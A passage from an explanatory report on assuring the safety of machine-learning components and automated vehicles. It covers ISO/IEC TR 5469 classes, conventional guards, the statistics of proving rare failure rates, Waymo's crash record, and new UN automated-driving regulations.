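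*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on a draft of TR 5469, gives redundancy as the remaining option if nobody can define a safe fallback or safe limits. Several learned components, preferably built by different teams with different data and sensors, vote on the answer. Redundancy lacks the main advantage of a conventional guard, because the developers have to show that the components don't make the same mistakes. TR 5469 suggests simulation for this, but a simulation can reveal a shared mistake only if its builders allowed for the conditions that cause it.

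### Where a guard works and where it fails

The robot is a favourable case because it is safe when it stands still, and because a laser scanner can detect a person without recognising one. A drone kept inside a geofence, a boundary it must not cross, is a similar case. The monitor needs only the drone's position and a map. A multicopter that flies at 20 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 60 m to stop before the boundary, and it can then hover.

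A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so its fallback has to be a turn. At 50 m/s and a 30° bank, the turn alone takes it about 440 m closer to a boundary straight ahead. The monitor also has to confirm that the airspace the drone turns into is empty, which the map does not show. Road vehicles have a similar problem when they stop in a live lane or in front of an ambulance entrance. In such cases the fallback becomes a driving task that also needs assurance.

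Perception is usually the harder problem. The hospital shuttle needs 10.5 m to stop from 20 km/h. A laser scanner can measure that far, but the area it monitors would often include people waiting at the kerb and, on bends, lamp posts and parked cars. A monitor that stopped for all of them would make the shuttle almost useless. To ignore the harmless ones, it would have to tell people from objects and judge who is about to step into the road. The developers chose a neural network because the shuttle had to recognise people, so a conventional monitor would face the same difficulty. A simple sensor might be enough at walking pace, but few operators would want to run the whole service at that speed.

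False alarms can make even a monitor that detects every hazard impractical. Suppose the robot's monitor makes ten checks a second and wrongly sees an obstacle in one check out of 10,000. The robot then stops needlessly about every 17 minutes, or 58 times in a 16-hour day. The makers could require three alarms in a row before the robot stops. If the errors were independent, this would reduce needless stops to about one in 3,000 years. It would also add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time and 62 cm to the limit. But a cloud of dust that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two as well, so the improvement could be much smaller.

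### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When a guard has to rely on learned perception, developers can try to detect when that perception is unreliable. One method compares each new input with the training data, so that the system slows down or hands over control when an image looks unfamiliar. Other methods examine the network's output or the activity of its internal units.

TR 5469 is cautious about all of these. Simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially for images, which can vary in a huge number of ways. The network's confidence score is also an unreliable warning, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Developers can also train a second network to predict when the first is wrong, but they must then justify how independent the two are.

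SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system described earlier, had a check of this kind. The check cut false positives by a factor of 14 but made the system miss pedestrians within 50 m about 18 times as often, mostly because it rejected images of one man in work clothes.

The main network had recognised the man correctly in those images, but the check rejected them because he looked unfamiliar. The result also depends on the fallback. SMIRK left unfamiliar cases to the driver, but a driverless shuttle would presumably have to brake for them. With SMIRK's design, the shuttle would then brake whether the check accepted or rejected the image, so the check would make no difference. The check also could not help with pedestrians the main network had missed, because it examined only those the network had found.

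### When the guard itself is learned

TR 5469 has its own example of a warehouse robot, in which the guard is partly learned. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional picture, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the robot. Existing standards cover the check but not the network. If a person is 2 m away and the network estimates 4 m, the check works correctly and the robot keeps going.

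The Bureau of Indian Standards edition grades such cases by how the AI is used. The examples below are invented, except for the distance network.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | The network that estimates distances for the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that warns technicians of brake wear |
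| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that could make automated decisions | A tool that generates code for the protective stop |
| B2 | Used only during development, without such decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The learned route planner |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that counts stock on a separate computer |

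The route planner belongs at level C, because it affects how often the guard has to act. Suppose the laser scanner fails to register one person in 1,000, perhaps because of dark clothing. If the planner drives at somebody once a month, the robot will hit a person about once in 83 years, but if it does so ten times a day, the same robot with the same guard will hit somebody about every 100 days. The makers don't have to trust the planner, but they do need some evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

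TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify further methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** nobody knows of suitable methods.

One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

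At levels A1 to C, developers can use existing standards for Class I and need additional requirements for Class II. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. At these levels, all learning has to finish before the system goes into service. At level D, the existing approach to risk reduction is sufficient for every class, and the AI may continue to learn in operation. TR 5469 puts the distance network at A1 and Class II. The route planner would be at level C, and in Class II if its makers could find suitable methods. The stock counter could be in any class as long as it stayed isolated.

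The boundary between Classes II and III is the weak point of this scheme. To justify Class II, developers list the properties the network needs, such as robustness, and find methods and acceptance criteria for each. They do this for three stages: acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. For the distance network, the criteria include test plans, independently reviewed results and a stopping rule chosen beforehand. These are sensible, but the example doesn't show how much risk they remove. A team could name a method for every property and still not know whether its network misses one person in 100 or one in a million.

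### Which older techniques still apply

An annex to TR 5469 goes through the techniques in the software part of IEC 61508. It is meant for Class I elements, but many of its comments also concern trained models.

| Technique | Assessment for AI |
|---|---|
| Black-box and performance testing | Applicable |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
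| Tracing system safety requirements to software requirements | As usual for general-purpose code; sometimes difficult for models, because requirements such as "detect all pedestrians" are hard to define |
| Coding standards | Applicable to libraries, very difficult for models |
| Structural coverage | Possible for libraries and the code that describes a model, but less informative than for ordinary code |
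| Formal proof | Possible for parts, hardly possible for a whole application |
| Diverse monitors | Possible, using conventional software or different AI |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate |

Most entries list the technique as applicable to AI as well, but a team can often carry out a technique without getting the usual assurance from it. For example, a single photograph could satisfy structural coverage for the shuttle's network. The techniques that keep most of their value either test behaviour from outside or concern the surrounding architecture. This is another reason to put as much of the safety function as possible into conventional parts.

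### The standards that will follow

The third edition of IEC 61508 will use the same classes. A 2025 draft of its scope covers Class I software, and covers Class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft makes no such provision for Class III software, although integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The final vote on the general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition.

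AI does not appear in IEC's list of significant changes to the software part. One of the changes could still help, because it moves software failure analysis from the final safety assessment to architecture design. Developers would then look for hazardous design decisions, which the older standards handle least well, while they can still change the design cheaply.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. Both are titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 of TS 22440 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC gave the work to a joint group of AI and functional safety experts, and the scope of the work explicitly includes conventional safety functions that guard AI. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 appears before TS 22440 is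 finished, it will refer manufacturers of Class II systems to an incomplete document.

The European railway committee is more doubtful about learned functions. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces much of its draft amendment to EN 50716, which was open for comment from April to 26 June 2026. The amendment adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. It lists four problems with machine learning in railway software that the committee is not yet confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development:

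- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse
- confirming that it has learned the right function
- coping with deliberate attacks and with models that learn correlations instead of causes

TR 5469 would put a network in Class II if its developers could find adequate methods for such problems, so the two committees could easily disagree about the same network.

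The amendment is more open to AI as a development tool. It clarifies that the standard's table of architectural techniques, which has an entry for AI, does not apply directly to support tools. A railway supplier could therefore use AI to draft test cases if it followed the standard's rules for tools. For cloud-based tools that keep changing, the supplier should also record the model and data versions and consider keeping local copies, so it can reproduce the results years later. For functions on the train itself, the committee's examples of suitable uses are all in areas that are not critical to safety. A supplier who wants a learned function on the train would therefore do best to keep it outside the safety-related software and use conventional equipment to guard it.

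## How much can testing and operating experience prove?

When no conventional function can guard a learned one, developers need evidence of how often the learned function fails. The most direct way to get it is to run the system and count failures. This works well for common failures, but for failures rare enough to be acceptable in a safety function, the test can take longer than the product's lifetime.

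### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To state an upper bound on p with confidence C, testers find the value of p at which a clean run would have a chance of only 1 − C:

p = −ln(1 − C) ÷ n

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the bound is about 3 ÷ n. The hospital shuttle's developers would need 3,000 low-sun encounters without a miss to show that the network misses at most one person in 1,000.

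Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the formula gives 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

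A death during the test raises the requirement. The multiplier increases from 3 to the expected number of deaths at which the probability of seeing no more deaths than the test did is 5%.

| Deaths during the test | Multiplier | Miles needed to show at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

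A fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one ten times as safe fails about one time in four. Measuring the death rate takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

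### Why the older standards could leave this out

Software engineers knew about this problem long before driverless taxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded at NASA that no statistical method could quantify the reliability of such software in a feasible amount of testing. They found that extrapolating from the falling number of bugs found during development did not help enough. They also doubted the claimed benefit of running several separately written programs, because the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. BMW's calculation for its three sensors also assumes independent failures.

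Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the work. They argued that engineers might sometimes build software that reliable, but could not demonstrate this reliability by testing alone.

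Conventional standards mostly call for a careful process instead. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because its committee did not trust the results of the available methods. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, even though the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that a standard is unlikely to require numbers that only some projects can produce. But he warns that teams that could produce them may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow the standard.

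Guidance for learned behaviour cannot avoid numerical claims as easily as guidance for hand-written code can, because learned components lack that code's track record and many of their requirements are error rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) says that most established ways of gaining assurance cannot be used with machine learning, so evidence from operation matters more.

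### Getting more from fewer miles

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report posted on a safety engineers' mailing list, suggested shortening the test by counting crashes, which are more common than deaths. About a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone. The argument works only if a driverless car's crash is no more likely to be fatal than a human driver's, which is uncertain because the two groups have different kinds of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers.

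Developers can also count leading indicators, such as late braking and near misses. This again assumes a stable ratio, here between warning events and crashes, and a software update can change that ratio. If an update makes the shuttle brake earlier and more often, near misses with pedestrians may fall while rear-end collisions increase.

**Conservative Bayesian inference** uses what an assessor believed before the test. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative version needs only one or two partial beliefs and assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with them.

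Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the design and earlier tests, that a car's fatality rate is at least ten times lower than the human rate. The least favourable case puts that 90% at exactly ten times lower and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. With p as the human rate, the confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers after n miles without a death is:

0.9e^(−0.1pn) ÷ (0.9e^(−0.1pn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

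Confidence reaches 95% after about 76 million miles. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need about 300 million, more than the simple formula requires. If a death occurred during the test, the least favourable case would place the initial 90% confidence on a car that can never kill anyone. The death would rule that car out, so no confidence would remain unless the assessor had also set a lower limit on the fatality rate.

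*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the same mailing list by a researcher who works on these methods, defends them as more realistic than the RAND calculation, since nobody develops a vehicle without reasons to expect it to be safe. It also concedes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. This dependence is the main weakness for learned components, because the 90% would have to come from evidence such as development records and test scores, and nobody has established how strongly those predict a fatality rate.

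All these calculations also need an assumption about how trials are related. If the shuttle passes the same crossing ten times in the same light, and the network would either succeed every time or fail every time, the ten passes amount to one trial and the bound is ten times weaker than it would be for independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by treating the probability of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown.

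**Scenario sampling** saves time by staging the situations that matter. On its usual route, the shuttle meets a pedestrian in low sun twice in 100 hours, so 3,000 encounters would take 150,000 hours. Testers could stage that many with dummies on a closed site in weeks. If the network misses none, they multiply the bound of one miss in 1,000 encounters by the rate of 0.02 encounters per hour and get at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, as in the ISO 21448 calculation. They then add the results for all the other scenarios.

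The total depends on accurate frequencies and a complete list of scenarios, because it omits any scenario missing from the list. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that such testing needs firmer statistics.

**Rare-event simulation** makes dangerous situations more common than they are in reality, then corrects the estimated crash rate for the difference. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one real encounter in 10,000. Engineers simulate 10,000 encounters, make the car ahead brake violently in one in ten, and see 20 crashes, all of them after violent braking. They count each crash as a thousandth of a crash, because violent braking was 1,000 times more common in the simulation than in reality. The estimate is 0.02 ÷ 10,000, or two crashes in a million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million encounters to produce 20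 crashes.

The method depends on the engineers having made the right danger more frequent in the simulation. If one more crash occurred in an encounter without violent braking, it would carry a weight of about 1.1 and raise the estimate more than fiftyfold. A simulation that happened to miss that crash would give a precise estimate that was far too low.

### When is a simulation credible?

A simulated result deserves trust if engineers have compared the simulator with reality in the ways that matter to that result. To check the shuttle's braking, they can compare simulated and measured stopping distances on dry and wet roads. To check its detector, they need to photograph real scenes, recreate them in the simulator and confirm that the network misses the same people in both. Images that look realistic to people are not enough, because the network may respond to details that people ignore.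 The simulated pedestrians also have to step into the road as often and as suddenly as real ones.

The comparison should use data that the engineers did not use to adjust the simulator. It should also cover the conditions of the claim, because agreement on dry roads is little evidence of agreement on ice. Crashes are particularly difficult to check because they tend to happen in extreme conditions, where there are few real measurements.

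*TeraSim* (2025) shows how much a simulated crash rate can depend on what the simulator includes. The simulator recreates ordinary traffic, and its developers used it to estimate the crash rate of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. After about 6,000 episodes, the estimate was 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one crash in about 240 miles, which is roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the planning software the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate leaves out the effect of camera and detector errors. The paper presents the result as validation of the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but producing an estimate doesn't show that it is accurate. A comparison with Autoware's record on comparable real roads would be much better evidence.

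Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes people make, but the sample includes only crashes between human drivers, so it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

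### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo also has the largest published operating record. Its latest release covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, as Loupia (2026) reported on 28 September in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo accumulated most of those miles with paying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody would drive that far before release.

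The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

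Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It takes them from the reports that operators must file with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and uses police reports to confirm serious injuries. It records the severity as unknown until it obtains the police report, so the count of three serious crashes could rise. The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169.

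The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding motorways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. That correction is open to dispute, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

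Time of day could also bias the comparison. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study of 127 million miles by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that the taxis drive more than most people do late at night, when crash rates are higher. With adjustments for place and time, the study reports reductions of 82% for injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% for airbag crashes (80% to 93%) and 90% for serious or fatal ones (78% to 100%).

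*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports a smaller but still large difference. The researchers read the operators' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged in which ones a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

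This study avoids Waymo's correction for unreported crashes but depends on the readers' judgement, mileage supplied by Waymo, and descriptions written by the operators. Jang used a language model to classify similar descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they worked from the same kind of text.

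Another criticism is that driverless taxis injure fewer people partly because they often travel empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 vehicles had no occupants. According to Jang, empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall rate of harmful crashes, but the injury figures are still biased.

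The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it reflects average human driving. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Insurance data suggest the age of the car makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models.

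Together, the studies provide strong evidence on frequent outcomes, showing that Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury and airbag crashes per mile than human drivers in the areas studied. They don't establish that driverless cars in general are safer, because other operators publish little or no mileage data.

### Deaths and new cities

Evidence about deaths remains thin. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the earlier 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about one involvement in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, so the absence of a fatal Waymo crash in those miles is only weak evidence of a lower rate. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six, and Waymo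 would need to have had no more than one to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes no separate fatality rate.

When an autonomous vehicle service enters a new city, it again has too few miles there to estimate its crash rate precisely. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes in about 560,000 miles, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin over 21 million miles.

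A large percentage reduction can be weak evidence when few crashes were expected. Waymo (2026), which added Atlanta to its analysis in June, reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes there over 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes in that distance, and a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta figures for airbag crashes are much more informative, because Waymo had two where human drivers would have had about 24.

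Good results in five areas give some reason to expect good results in a sixth, but the sixth may be snowy, and none of the five gets much snow. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' criticism that the taxis drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

### After a software update

The mileage total combines every software version Waymo has used. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them. Retraining a network can change its response to any image, including images the old version handled correctly. With hand-written code, a reviewer can often show that a change to the route display does not affect the brakes, but nobody can show that a change to a network's weights has such limited effects.

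Waymo defends the pooling as normal practice in vehicle safety research. It is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service, but much weaker as evidence for approving the next version. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If a new version came out every month, each would accumulate about 17 million miles. Driving that distance without a death would show only that the fatality rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate in the RAND report.

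Changes in more frequent outcomes can again be detected sooner. At its usual rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes in 17 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, it would have about 23, and a statistical test would detect the change more than four times in five. By then, however, the update would have caused about 11 additional injury crashes.

Before releasing a new version, developers therefore need to argue that some of the evidence from the old version still applies. They can compare the two versions on recorded drives, although the other road users in a recording can't react if the new version behaves differently. They can run the new version in the background while the old one drives. They can also release it to a few cars first, which limits the harm from a bad update but slows the collection of evidence.

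None of these shows that the update is harmless, so some doubt remains after each update. Suppose the old mileage gave the developers 95% confidence in a claim, and the comparison tests make them 99% sure that the update has not made the car worse. Their confidence in the claim for the new version is then at least 94% (95% + 99% − 100%). After ten such updates without new evidence, the guaranteed minimum falls to 85%. New miles can restore it, but only slowly if the claim is about deaths.

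Waymo makes a different argument, that repeated good results build confidence in the process it uses to approve each release. This resembles the reasoning behind functional safety standards, but Waymo can point to measured crash rates. The relevant number of trials is then the number of releases, not miles. If 30 releases in a row had turned out well, the formula at the start of this section would still allow about a one-in-ten chance that the next one would not.

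## What do regulators require before and after release?

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a driverless vehicle on the road before it has driven enough miles to prove it is safe. Approval of conventional vehicles mostly avoids this problem by using fixed tests. Under the UN regulation on car brakes, for example, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 m. City driving has no equivalent test, because any published list of situations would be incomplete and developers could tune their software to it.

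On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted two instruments on automated driving, a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) and UN Regulation No. 185. Both cover systems at SAE level 3 and above. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods with pass and fail limits, according to a summary by one of the drafting group's chairs, reproduced on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

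The rest of the vehicle is still subject to fixed tests. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so that they work for vehicles without driver controls. The hospital shuttle's brakes would therefore still have to pass a brake test.

### Who is bound, and when

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems share their technical content but come under different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's blog post, compares their legal effects.

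| | Global Technical Regulation | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Parties include | US, China, Canada, EU, Japan | EU, Japan, South Korea, UK |
| Effect | A template that each country may put into its own law | Binding on the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals |
| Who reviews the safety case | An assessor, depending on the country | The type approval authority |
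| Status in early December 2026 | Established on 24 June 2026 | Open to objections until about 30 January 2027 |

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the US, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and Russia among the 12 parties that voted for the GTR. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Voting for the GTR does not oblige a country to apply it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should start its national process but can decline if it tells WP.29 why.

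A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object to the UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will then take effect for every party that has neither objected nor opted out. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for this regulation. As of early December 2026, therefore, neither instrument by itself requires manufacturers to do anything.

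The EU has had its own similar regulation on fully automated vehicles since 2022. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, can approve small production series under it, but only after the manufacturer's safety management system has been certified, according to the KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. China is preparing mandatory standards for levels 3 and 4 that build on the GTR with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

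### Auditing the organisation

A safety management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage safety, from development to operation on the road. The draft GTR requires the manufacturer to have this system audited regularly, both internally and by outsiders, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

Under draft official guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should verify elements of the company's safety policy, including its safety principles and objectives, organisational structure, evidence of commitment to safety, and means of involving staff in a safety culture. At the shuttle's manufacturer, an auditor might check who can suspend the service when the detector misses too many wheelchair users, and whether that person's bonus depends on the service running.

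A crash in San Francisco shows why regulators care about this. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m.

The dragging was a technical failure, and a safety case could have addressed it by requiring the taxi to establish where a person was before moving again. Cruise's dealings with the authorities were a separate failure. Its staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day but did not mention it. They relied on a video to show it, and a poor internet connection interfered with the playback. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

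California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis the same year.

No test of the vehicle could have revealed how Cruise would behave after a crash. An audit might have, but Cruise had staff whose job was to talk to regulators, and an auditor who checked only that they existed would have been satisfied. One proposed change to the UN guidance would weaken it on this point. The earlier text referred to "effective communication channels" inside and outside the company, while the new text refers only to the channels' existence.

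### The safety case and the tests

The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, much like the one ISO/TS 5083 describes, arguing that the automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk within its ODD. The draft GTR's requirements are broad and set no numerical performance limits. One, quoted by Sidley, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". By contrast, the original version of the UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, which MarkLines reproduces, capped the speed at 60 km/h and allowed the system only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

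The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible and explain the tools' limits. The authority reviews all this and can demand demonstrations or more tests.

Proposals for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, fill in some of the detail:

- Manufacturers can describe how well their tests cover the ODD by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule, since none of these is enough alone.
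- The people who test how users interact with the system should resemble its expected users, so a company cannot test only its own engineers.
- If the vehicle has a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show that it has dealt with the cause before approval.
- The assessor can choose confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and can run some of them in simulation.

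For the shuttle, an assessor might place a dummy in a wheelchair on the outpatient crossing when the sun is low. The assessor can learn little about rare failures from a few such tests, but can use them to check the manufacturer's claims. If the safety case reports one missed detection in 1,000 and the shuttle fails to detect the dummy twice in 20 runs, the assessor has good reason to distrust the rest of the evidence.

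Root-cause analysis is harder when the behaviour is learned, especially in end-to-end systems, where one network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the views on these systems that Japan collected from governments and industry. Respondents broadly agreed that Regulation No. 185 can apply to them without treating them as a special case, and that explainability matters for finding root causes. They did not settle how a manufacturer would explain such a network's mistake.

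### Reports from service

After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Each vehicle must also have a recorder for safety-related data. Conventional approval includes checks after sale, but they mostly concern whether new vehicles still match the approved type. Under these requirements, the authority also learns whether its original approval decision was right.

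Some thresholds in the reporting duty depend on what triggers a vehicle's crash recorder, and manufacturers have objected that several of the triggers for heavy vehicles are unreliable signs of a crash. A trigger based on a sudden change of speed could also miss a collision with a pedestrian. If a 3-tonne shuttle hit a 70 kg person at 15 km/h, the impact itself would slow the shuttle by only about 0.3 km/h, which the trigger would miss. The reporting duty therefore cannot depend on such a trigger alone.

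SAE International proposed guidance under which a reported performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how severe it is. This is reasonable for minor events, but the manufacturer carries out the analysis and has an interest in the result. The motoring federation FIA regards operational experience as the true test and wants the rules to change as evidence accumulates (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

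### The competent and careful driver

Both instruments require a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a stricter benchmark than the average human driving used in the Waymo comparisons. Before Britain passed its own law, the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

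There is no agreed way to measure the chosen benchmark. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. They may compare the system with a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly, and the proposal does not presume that either approach is better. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) mentions one way to define competent driving, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of the driving.

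The choice could decide whether the shuttle passes. The UN lane-keeping regulation includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to notice a risk and another 0.75 to begin braking. At 20 km/h, that driver would travel 6.4 m before braking, compared with 2.8 m for the shuttle, so the shuttle would do well on reaction time. But a careful driver would rarely miss a wheelchair user in daylight, and the shuttle's detector misses one in five. The manufacturer could make the system look better than it is by choosing only scenarios in which the detector has found everyone.

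### Four criteria for acceptable risk

"Unreasonable risk" also needs a definition before anyone can test a claim about it. Safety engineers have several, which mostly come from other industries.

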